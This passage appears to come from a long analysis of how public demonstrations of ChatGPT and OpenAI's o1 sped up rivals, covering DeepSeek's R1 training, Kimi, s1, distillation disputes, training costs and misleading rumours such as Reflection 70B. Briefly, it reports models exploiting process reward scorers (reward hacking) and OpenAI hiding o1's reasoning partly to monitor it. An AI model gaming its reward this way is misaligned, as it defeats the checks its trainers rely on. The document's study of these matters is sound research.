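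Alpaca was itself an existence proof because it showed that a small model could follow instructions after very little extra training. Taori and colleagues wrote that publishing their recipe "reveals the feasibility of certain capabilities", which could help people who wanted to cause harm but might also prompt academics to work on defences. Because the recipe was so simple, they thought that releasing the data and code as well would add little risk. They evidently thought that, for a method this cheap and easy, knowing the idea gave people most of the useful information.

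### How much of the wave was already on its way

Counts of Chinese models seem to show a rush after ChatGPT. Institutes under China's science ministry reported in May 2023 that Chinese organisations had released 79 large language models. Li and Baptista, in *China launched 79 AI large language models since 2020*, give the figures by year:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023, to late May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
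| China | 2 | 30 | 28 | 19 |
| United States | 11 | 30 | 37 | 18 |

Sixty of the 79 Chinese models came out before 2023, so ChatGPT could have prompted at most about a quarter of them. The largest jump, from two models to 30, came in 2021, the year after GPT-3. But monthly releases in China rose after ChatGPT, from 2.3 in 2022 to nearly four in early 2023, while those in the United States rose only from 3.1 to about 3.7.

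Caixin's *Year in Review* (2023) cites a consultancy's count of some 130 Chinese models by July 2023, 64 of them launched that year, or about nine a month. This count and the one by the ministry's institutes may use different definitions, since the institutes included only models with more than a billion parameters. But they roughly agree about the years before 2023, for which the institutes counted 60 models and the consultancy about 66. If the counts are comparable, most of the 64 launches came in June and July, more than six months after ChatGPT, which is about when we would expect projects begun in response to it to appear.

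Besides having ChatGPT as an example, developers could by then start from LLaMA or ChatGLM-6B and copy Alpaca's recipe, so a new model might take a few days' work. A count of models gives a model built this way the same weight as a large one trained from scratch. The count can show that more groups were building models, but not how much they invested or whether they learned anything from ChatGPT except that chatbots were popular.

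Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI became public in January 2023, but the companies were already discussing more funding in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release. By contrast, Wang Huiwen, a founder of the Chinese delivery company Meituan, decided to start an AI company after seeing ChatGPT. In February 2023 he offered $50 million of his own money and advertised for researchers. Alibaba later invested billions of dollars in at least five leading AI start-ups, according to MERICS, while continuing to develop its own models.

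So ChatGPT led companies that had already prepared to launch sooner, and led some others to begin. Without it, another product would probably have proved the demand before long. Pichai thought Google was months from a launch, and OpenAI had GPT-4 in development. But this wasn't certain. Character.AI, a start-up whose founders came from Google, had opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022 without alarming Google. Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a model for scientists, in November 2022 after it generated false research. If Google had released a cautious, limited chatbot in mid-2023, its rivals might have concluded that demand was much weaker.

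### Knowing whom to hire

OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT credited more than 80 people by name, at least eight of whom had also co-written the InstructGPT paper. A rival could therefore see which skills to hire for, such as experience in training models on human rankings, and who had them. Before the launch, it might have hired specialists in some other approach to conversational AI.

Several Chinese start-ups used the example of ChatGPT without hiring the people who had built it. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI in 2023, had done research at Google and Meta. Wang Xiaochuan, who founded Baichuan that year, had run a search-engine company, and Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, had once headed Google in China. None of the three had worked on ChatGPT. They could use its success to attract investors and staff, but they had to learn the method from published papers and their own experiments.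 Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, also in 2023, said in 2024 that nobody on its V2 team had come back from abroad. DeepSeek's later success suggests that a follower with capable researchers and enough chips doesn't need recruits from the leader.

Other companies did hire people from OpenAI's list. Igor Babuschkin and Kyle Kosic were among the founders of xAI, which Elon Musk announced in July 2023. Schulman moved to Anthropic in 2024, and in 2025 Meta made Shengjia Zhao chief scientist of its new AI laboratory. Fortune (2025) reports that dozens of leading OpenAI researchers left for that laboratory and for Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. Altman claimed that Meta had offered signing bonuses of $100 million, though he had reason to make its offers sound desperate.

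Staff also moved to the leading company. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz left Google for OpenAI in 2022, worked on ChatGPT, and later helped to found Thinking Machines before returning to OpenAI in January 2026. By then, nobody in the industry doubted that chatbots were possible or that people would pay for them, so companies must have had other reasons to bid for such researchers.

Suppose a company can hire either of two equally able recruits, only one of whom has worked for the leader. The outsider can help the team with ten approaches to try carry out its 5.5 expected tests, while the leader's former employee knows which approach works, so the team needs only one test. The team saves 4.5 tests on average because the recruit brings knowledge of the method, which the demonstration didn't reveal. If each test is a full-size run that takes 20 units of compute, that saves 90 units. A company that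 spends billions of dollars on computing could therefore pay the recruit an enormous salary and still save money.

Real offers also reflect a researcher's ordinary skill and the value of taking them away from a competitor, so salaries don't measure how much knowledge of methods has moved between companies. That knowledge can also move before any demonstration. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, and by the time the InstructGPT paper came out, its co-author Amanda Askell was at Anthropic too. Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT existed, but its founders and staff already knew a good deal about how OpenAI built its models, so Claude is a doubtful example of multiple discovery.

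## The reproductions of o1, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI had published most of ChatGPT's method before the launch. When it announced the results of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, it kept most of the method secret. Within five months, five other developers had released models that also worked through long chains of thought, and two of these models beat the maths score OpenAI had announced. DeepSeek built one of the two and published its method and some of its costs, so we can follow its work in unusual detail.

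### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes o1's training only in general terms. OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. On AIME, a difficult maths exam for American high-school students, o1 solved 74.4% of the 2024 problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, solved 9.3%. The public could use only an early version, o1-preview, which solved 44.6%.

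OpenAI published two graphs showing that o1's AIME score rose smoothly with both the amount of reinforcement learning and the time o1 spent thinking. Anyone trying to reproduce o1 who had seen a small gain from a little reinforcement learning could infer that more would help. OpenAI also published o1-preview's complete reasoning on a few problems, so readers could see it identify mistakes and try another approach.

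OpenAI did not disclose the learning algorithm, the training problems, how it judged answers, the size of the model or the amount of compute. Users saw a summary of the reasoning instead of the original. OpenAI said it hid the original for competitive advantage, for user experience, and so that it could monitor reasoning it had not trained to look acceptable. On the ladder of information, groups trying to reproduce o1 had an outline and a handful of samples.

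### The followers' scores

The table gives each developer's own figure for AIME 2024, with one attempt per problem.

| Model | Developer | Released | Days after o1-preview | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 69 | 52.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 77 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 98 | 73.3 (version of 21 January) |
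| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 79.8 |
| s1-32B | Stanford University and others | 31 January 2025 | 141 | 56.7 |

Two followers passed o1-preview within 11 weeks, but nobody passed the 74.4% that OpenAI had reported for o1 until day 130. By then OpenAI had announced o3, which it said scored 96.7%.

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and small differences in score mean little. The exam also took place before some of these developers collected their training data. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) say in *DeepSeek-R1* that they removed text matching the test questions, but that their filter could not catch paraphrases. R1 did almost as well (78.8%) on a Chinese competition held after its base model's July 2024 data cut-off, so leaked answers probably don't explain much of its score.

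Guo and colleagues compare R1 with OpenAI's December version of o1. R1 matched o1 in maths, where o1 scored 79.2% on AIME, and was about as good at programming contests. It scored lower than o1 on a set of hard science questions (71.5% to 75.7%) and on short factual questions (30.1% to 47.0%).

### Training R1-Zero by checking its answers

DeepSeek began with V3-Base, a large model that it had trained to predict text. From this it first made R1-Zero, using reinforcement learning alone and no worked examples of reasoning. Each training step went as follows:

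1. DeepSeek gave the model 32 questions with answers that a program could check, such as maths problems with a known result or programming tasks with tests.
2. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, putting its reasoning first and its final answer after it.
3. The program rewarded each answer for being correct and for following the required format.
4. The training software compared each answer's reward with the rewards for the other 15 answers to the same question.
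5. It then adjusted the model's parameters to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

DeepSeek repeated this 10,400 times, so the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. The comparison within each group gives the algorithm its name, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). If answer i earns reward r_i, its score, or advantage, is

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

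Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the format reward is the same for all. If four of the 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, it scores +3.87, so the model learns most from a rare success. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

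Two further rules keep training stable. One limits how far a single update can change the probability of an answer, and the other penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

PPO, the older algorithm that OpenAI had used for InstructGPT, needs a second model of about the same size to predict an answer's final reward from its unfinished text. This prediction is hard when the answering model may later reverse what it has written. In a test on a smaller model, Guo and colleagues found that PPO nearly equalled GRPO once they had tuned it carefully, though it used more memory and computing. So a lab could probably have reproduced o1 without GRPO.

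R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and looked for alternatives. The word "wait" hardly appeared in its early reasoning but became common after about 8,000 steps. DeepSeek had rewarded only correct answers and the right format, so a lab could produce reasoning similar to o1's without knowing what o1's looked like.

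But R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. DeepSeek then started again from V3-Base and made R1 in four stages. The last column of the table gives scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well a model answers general requests.

| Model | How DeepSeek trained it | AIME 2024 (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on V3-Base | 77.9 | 24.7 |
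| Dev1 | Fine-tuning V3-Base on thousands of R1-Zero's correct answers, rewritten to be readable | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning V3-Base on 800,000 examples, including 600,000 reasoning answers mostly from the previous stage | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | More reinforcement learning, with added rewards for being helpful and harmless | 79.8 | 87.6 |

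These stages turned R1-Zero into a usable product but added less than two points to its AIME score. A lab that only wanted to match o1 at maths could have stopped at R1-Zero.

### Moonshot's similar recipe

Moonshot AI released Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. According to *Kimi k1.5* (2025), by the company's Kimi Team, Moonshot first fine-tuned its model on a small set of long, verified solutions. It then had the model write several answers to each problem, rewarded the correct ones, and compared each reward with the average for that problem. This method is nearly the same as GRPO, except that it doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

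The Kimi Team also trained without a second model to predict rewards, but for a different reason from DeepSeek's. A second model would penalize a wrong step immediately, even if the model being trained later corrected it and reached the right answer. The team wanted to encourage that kind of recovery from mistakes.

Moonshot's team explains why long chains of thought can replace explicit search. A search program explores several branches of a problem, judges them and returns to an earlier point when one fails. All of these steps can be written out as one long text, so a model with enough room to write can learn to search this way. Moonshot raised k1.5's limit to 128,000 tokens during training, and the model's performance kept improving as the limit rose.

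Moonshot and DeepSeek chose their training problems differently. Moonshot left out multiple-choice questions because a model can guess the answer, and dropped any problem that its model could answer within eight tries without reasoning. DeepSeek used 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. Both approaches worked, which suggests there was no single correct one.

The search is then shorter than in the ten-approach example, where only one approach works. If m of n approaches work, a team trying them in random order needs (n + 1)/(m + 1) tests on average. With ten approaches, that is 5.5 tests if one works and 2.75 if three do. When working approaches are common, a demonstration can therefore save a follower fewer tests by ruling out approaches.

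OpenAI's announcement was available to both companies, so their simultaneous success is not a multiple discovery in the usual sense. The Kimi Team cites the announcement for the idea of using reinforcement learning to train a model to produce chains of thought, and says that earlier published work had not produced competitive results.

### An open record of a search

A group based mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University started from the same announcement but tried a different approach. Their paper, *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024), records their work from the day OpenAI announced o1 until 8 October, including plans and failures. They hoped that publishing their attempts would spare other groups some of the trial and error. They did not aim to match o1, which they thought extremely difficult with the information and resources they had.

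They began with the eight samples of reasoning that OpenAI had published. They counted tokens, lines and words, and found that harder problems had longer reasoning. Words such as "consider" and "if" often marked places where the model weighed several paths, and "wait" and "alternatively" marked places where it changed its approach. Two doctoral students in mathematics then mapped the structure of o1's reasoning. The group concluded that its training examples needed to contain mistakes and corrections as well as the successful path.

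It explored four ways of producing them:

- building a tree of possible steps, with another model judging each step, and turning the search into a text
- letting the model itself choose whether to continue, go back, reflect or stop
- having one model solve a problem while another criticised it
- asking people to write down everything they thought while solving a problem

Most of the group's work went into the tree. The group's 7-billion-parameter models scored about eight percentage points higher on a set of 500 maths problems when trained on 327 examples that kept the wrong steps than when trained on direct solutions.

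Qin and colleagues had learned something about o1, but they tried to construct good reasoning for a model to imitate, whereas R1-Zero developed its own reasoning from a reward for correct answers. OpenAI had named reinforcement learning in its announcement, but the samples drew attention to what the reasoning looked like. So a group that knew the outline of the method could still spend weeks on a more complicated one than it needed. Other groups also guessed wrongly about o1. Qin's group had only 26 days and far less compute than DeepSeek, so we can't tell whether it would have found the simpler method with more time and compute.

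### What o1 changed in the developers' plans

DeepSeek introduced GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used to train R1, in February 2024, seven months before o1. The paper described a 7-billion-parameter model called DeepSeekMath, whose score on a standard set of maths problems rose from 46.8% to 51.7% with reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues credit Junxiao Song with proposing GRPO and introducing automatic checks for maths. Song and DeepSeekMath's first author, Zhihong Shao, were both core contributors to R1.

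The DeepSeekMath paper, however, gave little reason to expect anything like R1. DeepSeek's researchers found that reinforcement learning made the model give its correct answers more consistently but didn't increase the range of problems it could solve if allowed many attempts. They concluded that the training had not improved the model's fundamental abilities. OpenAI's graph, on which the score kept rising with more reinforcement learning, was evidence that the method could go much further. If DeepSeek's researchers still held their earlier view in September 2024, o1 gave them a strong reason to drop it.

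DeepSeek also had evidence from its own early experiments. Models of 7 and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful gains on AIME, but one with about 30 billion gave promising results, which Guo and colleagues say allowed them to scale up with confidence. Wiener's comparison with codebreaking fits best here, because a team that knew about o1 could blame the first failures on the size of the model when it might otherwise have given up on the idea. But DeepSeek has not dated the experiments, so some may have come before o1.

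Moonshot seems to have doubted the value of long chains of thought more than their feasibility. Flood Sung, a researcher who worked on k1.5, later wrote that a colleague had shown more than a year earlier that they worked, using a small model doing arithmetic. Moonshot had not pursued this because long answers are slow and expensive to produce. When o1 came out, the company decided that the better results were worth the cost. By mid-November it had announced a first reasoning model for maths.

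These accounts suggest that o1 changed priorities at laboratories that already had most of the components, which were fairly widely available. Qin and colleagues trace the idea of improving a model with its own reasoning back to STaR, a 2022 method in which a model writes out explanations and learns from those that lead to correct answers. In January 2025 Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate a rival's originality. But DeepSeek knew what o1 could do, so "independently" can only mean without access to OpenAI's method.

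We still don't know when these laboratories would have built reasoning models without o1. Rumours of OpenAI's project had circulated since November 2023, so some followers may have started before the announcement. In the industries Mansfield and the Yale group studied, a rival that appeared within six months of the leader had usually started before the leader's announcement. That pattern is a poor guide here because the work was so quick. DeepSeek's two main training runs took 198 and about 80 hours on 512 chips, or less than 12 days in total. A company with a strong base model could have begun after o1 and finished well within four months.

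### The allegation that DeepSeek copied OpenAI

In late January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation, which it suspected came from DeepSeek. It did not publish the evidence or say that DeepSeek had copied o1 in particular. (Anthropic accused DeepSeek of distilling its Claude models in 2026.)

If DeepSeek had trained R1 on o1's answers, much of its saving would have come from distillation instead of from o1's demonstration that the capability was possible. Guo and colleagues write that they trained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include text from OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that some of the web pages contained many answers written by those models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. During peer review at Nature, which published the paper in September 2025, they also denied that R1 had learned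 by copying OpenAI's reasoning.

By DeepSeek's account, it could have had help from OpenAI's older models but hardly any from o1. The base model's data ended in July 2024, two months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1-preview, and R1-Zero's training used no examples of anyone's reasoning. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek could have collected only answers and summaries unless it found a way around the restriction.

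Outsiders can't fully check this, because DeepSeek released the model's parameters but not its training data. They can, however, test the method on other models. Within days of R1's release, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, used similar reinforcement learning to teach a 3-billion-parameter model to check and revise its attempts at a number puzzle, for about $30 of computing. That model came from Alibaba's Qwen family, which may also have been trained with help from other companies' models. The experiment at least supports DeepSeek's claim that a model can learn such behaviour by trial and error.

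### Cheap copies of another model's reasoning

Other followers openly trained on a stronger model's answers. The Shanghai group had first built its own examples, but by 22 November 2024 it was collecting them from OpenAI's o1 models. In the second part of *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) prompted these models to write long solutions and fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on tens of thousands of them. The fine-tuned model solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems, compared with 12 for o1-preview and 21 for the smaller but stronger o1-mini. A one-problem lead doesn't establish that it was better than o1-preview, but the two were clearly comparable on this exam.

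Huang and colleagues were uneasy about their own success. They wrote that many groups were distilling o1 without disclosing it, which made it hard to tell who had found a method and who had copied the results of someone else's. If they were right, some of the quick followers of autumn 2024 provide little evidence of how much an existence proof helps.

The model s1 was even cheaper. Its developers took 1,000 questions, collected reasoning and answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them in 26 minutes on 16 chips. One developer estimated that renting the chips cost about $20. With a rule that extended the model's reasoning when it would have ended early, s1 scored 56.7% on AIME, higher than o1-preview's score.

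As with Alpaca's $600, this is the price of the last step only. Alibaba had trained the 32-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens, which by the usual approximation took

6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion = 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or nearly as much as Epoch AI estimates for the whole of R1. The developers of s1 also needed Google's reasoning model to exist and to show its reasoning. Hiding o1's chains of thought protected OpenAI only until a rival displayed its own. DeepSeek's R1-Lite preview did so 69 days after the announcement.

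Copying good reasoning can work better for a smaller model than discovering it. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on AIME when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when DeepSeek instead fine-tuned it on 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning by DeepSeek's own larger models. A developer that can train on a stronger model's reasoning therefore saves much more than one that knows only that such a model exists.

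### What R1 cost

Many people used $5.576 million as R1's cost when comparing it with American models. DeepSeek had published that figure in December 2024 as the cost of training V3, the model R1 was built on, and had said it excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Guo and colleagues gave the costs of the reasoning stages separately in the Nature version of the R1 paper. Both sets of figures assume that each H800 chip rents for $2 an hour.

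| | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training V3 | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

Turning V3 into R1 took 5% of these chip-hours and cost $294,000. This figure excludes salaries and the preliminary experiments with the 30-billion-parameter model, which ran on a different kind of chip. Those experiments are part of the search cost, which knowing about o1 should have reduced the most.

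Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and, speculatively, that training o1 took 4 × 10²⁵. The o1 estimate assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and that the reinforcement learning took relatively little compute. Most of the R1 estimate is also for its base model, V3, since training V3's 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The tenfold gap is therefore mainly between GPT-4o and V3, two models that don't reason at length, and is weak evidence that reproducing o1's reasoning took less compute than developing it.

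V3 takes less compute to train because it uses only a small part of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek did not learn this from o1, since it had already used this type of design in V2, which it released in May 2024, before o1 came out. GPT-4o also came out that May, seven months before V3. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold a year, a twofold saving over those seven months would be normal. Better design, and possibly errors in the guess about o1, would have to account for the rest.

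OpenAI has not published what it spent on o1's reinforcement learning or on the experiments before it, so we can't compare the two companies' spending on the stage that DeepSeek was reproducing. The ten-approach example gives a rough estimate of what o1's demonstration might have saved. Suppose each test required a run the size of R1-Zero's, which cost $202,000. A team that gave the idea a 30% chance would expect to spend $5.8 million per success. After a demonstration, it would expect to spend $1.1 million, or $0.5 million if it could also rule out six approaches. The saving would be nearly as much as V3 cost to train, though DeepSeek could test ideas on smaller models for much less.

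### The report of two weeks at Anthropic

The fastest reported reproduction is also the least documented. Epoch AI repeats a word-of-mouth report that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Epoch AI finds this believable but offers no other evidence. The report includes no score, so Anthropic might have confirmed that the approach worked without matching o1.

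Judging by how long R1-Zero took to train, a company with a good base model and plenty of chips could have got the approach to work in two weeks. That would leave very little time to search for a method, so Anthropic would have needed either to have one already in development or to guess correctly from the outline. Its first public reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out on 24 February 2025, 165 days after OpenAI announced o1. If the report is true, Anthropic spent only about a tenth of that time getting the approach to work. Epoch AI also points out that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so counting from the announcement may make all the followers seem to have caught up faster than they did.

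## Misleading leaks and rumours as partial existence proofs

Rumours, leaks and unverified claims are partial existence proofs that can mislead a follower. A rival that heard in 2024 that Anthropic had reproduced o1's approach in two weeks, for example, would have had to decide how far to believe it. A follower may hear of a success that never happened and become too confident that the goal is within reach. It may also hear of a real success but get a wrong account of the method, and so start with the wrong approaches.

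### The cost of a false report and of a wrong tip

The team with ten approaches to test thinks there is a 30% chance that one of them works. It then hears that a rival has succeeded. Suppose that such reports appear 80% of the time when the goal is reachable and 40% of the time when it isn't. Out of 100 goals like this one, 30 are reachable, and 24 of those produce a report. The other 70 are unreachable, but 28 of them produce a report too. The team should therefore raise its belief to

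24 / (24 + 28) = 0.46

and its search cost per success falls from 28.8 units to

5.5 + 10 × 28/24 = 17.2

The report is twice as likely to appear when the goal is reachable as when it isn't, so it halves the spending on impossible projects, from 23.3 units per success to 11.7. A team that values the capability at 25 units would have stayed out without the report but now goes in, even though the report is more likely to be false than true. The gamble is sensible because it gains 3.6 units on average, but 54% of the time the team will run all ten tests and find nothing.

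Now suppose a credible demonstration has shown that the goal is reachable, and the team also gets a tip naming four approaches. If the right approach is one of them, the team needs 2.5 tests on average. If it isn't, the team wastes four tests and then needs an average of (1 + 2 + ... + 6)/6 = 3.5 more to find it among the other six, or 7.5 in total.

| What the team has | Belief that the goal is reachable | Search cost per success |
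|---|---|---|
| Nothing from outside | 30% | 28.8 |
| An unreliable report of success | 46% | 17.2 |
| A credible demonstration | 100% | 5.5 |
| A demonstration and a correct tip | 100% | 2.5 |
| A demonstration and a wrong tip | 100% | 7.5 |

If the tip is right with probability q, the average is 2.5q + 7.5(1 − q), which is below 5.5 whenever q is above 0.4. Four approaches picked at random would include the right one 40% of the time, so the tip helps as long as it is better than chance.

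A wrong tip does more harm to a team that isn't sure the goal can be reached. Suppose the team that has heard only the unreliable report thinks the tip is 80% likely to be right if the goal is reachable. After four failures, its belief that the goal is reachable falls from 46% to 15%, and testing the other six approaches would cost 38.5 units per success. If it values the capability at 25 units, it gives up, even if one of those six would work. A team that has seen a credible demonstration keeps going, and the wrong tip adds only two tests to its search.

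### Argentina's claim of controlled fusion

On 24 March 1951, President Juan Perón of Argentina announced that Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist working there, had produced a controlled release of energy from nuclear fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei that powers the sun. Nobody had yet tested a full hydrogen bomb, let alone a fusion reactor. Perón's claim was false. Physics Today's *End of a Project* (1953) repeated an unconfirmed newspaper report that Argentina had dismissed all 300 workers at Richter's island laboratory and arrested him.

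When Lyman Spitzer, an astronomer at Princeton, heard the news, he quickly decided that the claim was probably wrong, according to Energy Encyclopedia's *Stellarator Concept*. But he began to think about how magnetic fields might hold a gas hot enough for fusion, and came up with the stellarator, a device that confines the gas using external magnetic coils. He described it to the US Atomic Energy Commission on 11 May, 48 days after Perón's announcement, and sent in a written proposal in July, according to OSTI's *Origins of U.S. International Fusion Collaborations*. His first machine was ready for experiments in the autumn of 1953.

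It isn't clear how much Spitzer's belief changed. OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, describes him as wondering how the Argentines had done it, which suggests that he took the claim more seriously than Energy Encyclopedia's account implies. If he thought the claim was probably false, it can't have made him much more confident that controlled fusion was possible, but it may have made him think about a question he was well prepared to answer. Bostrom's attention hazard works this way, though nobody here was trying to do harm. The ten-approach example leaves out this effect because a report in it can only change the team's belief.

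Spitzer might have turned to fusion anyway. He had studied hot gas between the stars for several years and had recently heard Hannes Alfvén lecture on plasmas, which are gases hot enough to conduct electricity, according to slides from Princeton's plasma laboratory (PPPL, 2024). He and the physicist John Wheeler had also been considering a research programme on thermonuclear explosions. In 1950, before Perón's announcement, the Soviet physicists Andrei Sakharov and Igor Tamm had proposed confining a plasma with magnets. So the false claim probably made American work start sooner, but other physicists already had the idea.

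Richter's claim gave Spitzer no working method to copy and no useful indication of how hard the problem was. *Proyecto Huemul*, published by ITER, the international fusion project in France, calls the road from Spitzer's machine "long, arduous and often frustrating". An American laboratory did not get more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the target holding the fuel until December 2022, more than 70 years after Perón's announcement.

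### Rumours about language models, 2021 to 2024

In August 2021 Andrew Feldman, head of the AI chip company Cerebras, told Wired that he expected GPT-4 to have about 100 trillion parameters, based on his conversations with OpenAI. Before the model's release in March 2023, people shared charts that showed GPT-3 as a dot beside an enormous circle representing GPT-4. Altman called one of them "complete bullshit". OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, and the most widely repeated estimate of about 1.8 trillion parameters also comes from a leak. If that estimate is right, the rumour exaggerated the model's size about 55-fold.

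The rumour was right that a stronger model was coming, but it gave a false idea of the execution cost. Training 100 trillion parameters on only as much text as GPT-3 would take

6 × 100 trillion × 300 billion = 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

or nearly nine times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. A follower that believed the rumour might have concluded that it could not afford to compete. If any did, the belief didn't stop others for long, since Meta and DeepSeek later matched GPT-4 with models of well under a trillion parameters. The clearest effect was on the public's expectations, and Altman said that people were "begging to be disappointed".

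By contrast, *CodeFusion*, an October 2023 paper by Microsoft researchers about a small experimental model for writing code, listed GPT-3.5 Turbo in a table as having 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, and because Microsoft was OpenAI's main partner, many readers took the figure for a leak. The researchers soon withdrew the paper and explained that they had taken the number from a press article and had no direct knowledge of it.

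The withdrawal shows that the figure had no good source, but it could still be roughly right. OpenAI sold GPT-3.5 Turbo at a tenth of the price of its predecessor, which suggested a smaller model. In 2024, researchers at the University of Southern California inferred from GPT-3.5 Turbo's outputs that its internal layers were about as wide as those of a typical 7-billion-parameter model, though it could be larger if it used only some of its parameters at a time. A follower could reasonably have taken the figure as encouragement to build a small chatbot. But Meta had already released Llama 2 in versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters, so it is hard to credit a later small model to the figure.

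The Q* reports were mostly right about the capability. On 22 November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had sent the company's board a letter warning about a project called Q*, which could solve maths problems at primary-school level and which some staff thought might be a breakthrough. Reuters had not seen the letter, and a source told The Verge that the board never received one. But Altman called the story an "unfortunate leak", and in July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry. OpenAI released o1, the result of that work, in September.

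Outsiders had to guess at the method, and many started from the name. Q usually denotes the value of an action in reinforcement learning, and A* is a classic algorithm for searching through possible paths, so Q* suggested a combination of the two. In June 2024, researchers at Skywork AI and Nanyang Technological University published a method, also called Q*, that uses estimated values to guide a search over reasoning steps. This is fairly direct evidence that the guess influenced research, although the method was worth studying even if it was unrelated to OpenAI's project.

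Reflection 70B was a false demonstration. On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran the start-up HyperWrite, released the model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and called it the world's best open model. He said he had trained it to notice and correct its own mistakes, and he published scores above those of GPT-4o on several tests. Independent testers could not reproduce the scores, and Shumer apologised within a week. His collaborator Sahil Chaudhary later said that an error in the test code had inflated some of the scores.

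People acted on Shumer's claim immediately by downloading, hosting and testing the model, but they lost only days because he had released the parameters and anyone could check them. A similar claim about a secret model would have taken much longer to disprove. A week after Shumer's release, OpenAI announced o1 and published samples in which the model corrected its own mistakes. Someone who had believed Shumer would have been right that training a model to correct its own mistakes could work, though Reflection 70B was no evidence for it.

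### Tree search and step-by-step rewards

Many groups that tried to reproduce o1 believed it relied on tree search and on models that score each step of a solution. Neither turned out to be necessary to match its results.

A tree search starts from the problem and branches into possible first steps, then branches from each of those into possible next steps, and so on. Another model scores the partial solutions, and the program extends the most promising one. When a path fails, the program goes back and tries a different branch. Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind used in its Go-playing program AlphaGo, keeps updating its estimate of how good each step is, based on the results of the attempts that include it.

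The step-by-step scorer is called a process reward model. Suppose a language model works through an equation in six steps and makes a sign error in the third. A program that checks only the answer can detect that the solution is wrong but can't locate the error. A process reward model should approve the first two steps and reject the third, which gives the language model more to learn from and helps a tree search choose where to continue.

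It was reasonable to think o1 used these methods. OpenAI had published research on process reward models in 2023, along with 800,000 human judgments of individual steps. In o1's published samples, the model repeatedly dropped one line of reasoning and tried another, which looks like backtracking in a tree search. People who thought Q* was a search algorithm already expected OpenAI to use one.

Qin and colleagues made this inference from the samples, so they put most of their work into building trees of reasoning steps, with a process reward model to mark the wrong ones. Fixed search rules gave the model little freedom to decide when to go back. The trees also contained many useless steps, and the finished text was sometimes illogical. By November, the group was presenting distillation from o1 as a cheaper and more reliable source of training data in *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024).

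Other researchers still thought search was central. In December 2024, *Scaling of Search and Learning* set out a plan for reproducing o1 with four components: a good starting model, reward design, search and learning. The paper described the existing open-source attempts as parts or variants of this plan. The next month, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI matched o1's maths scores without tree search or process reward models.

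DeepSeek had tried both. In the section of *DeepSeek-R1* on unsuccessful attempts, Guo and colleagues give three problems with process reward models:

- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether a step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and people can't label enough steps.
- The model being trained learns to exploit the scorer's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. Retraining the scorer takes more computing and complicates the whole process.

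They found process reward models useful for choosing the best of several finished answers, but thought the benefit was too small to justify the extra computing they would require in large-scale training.

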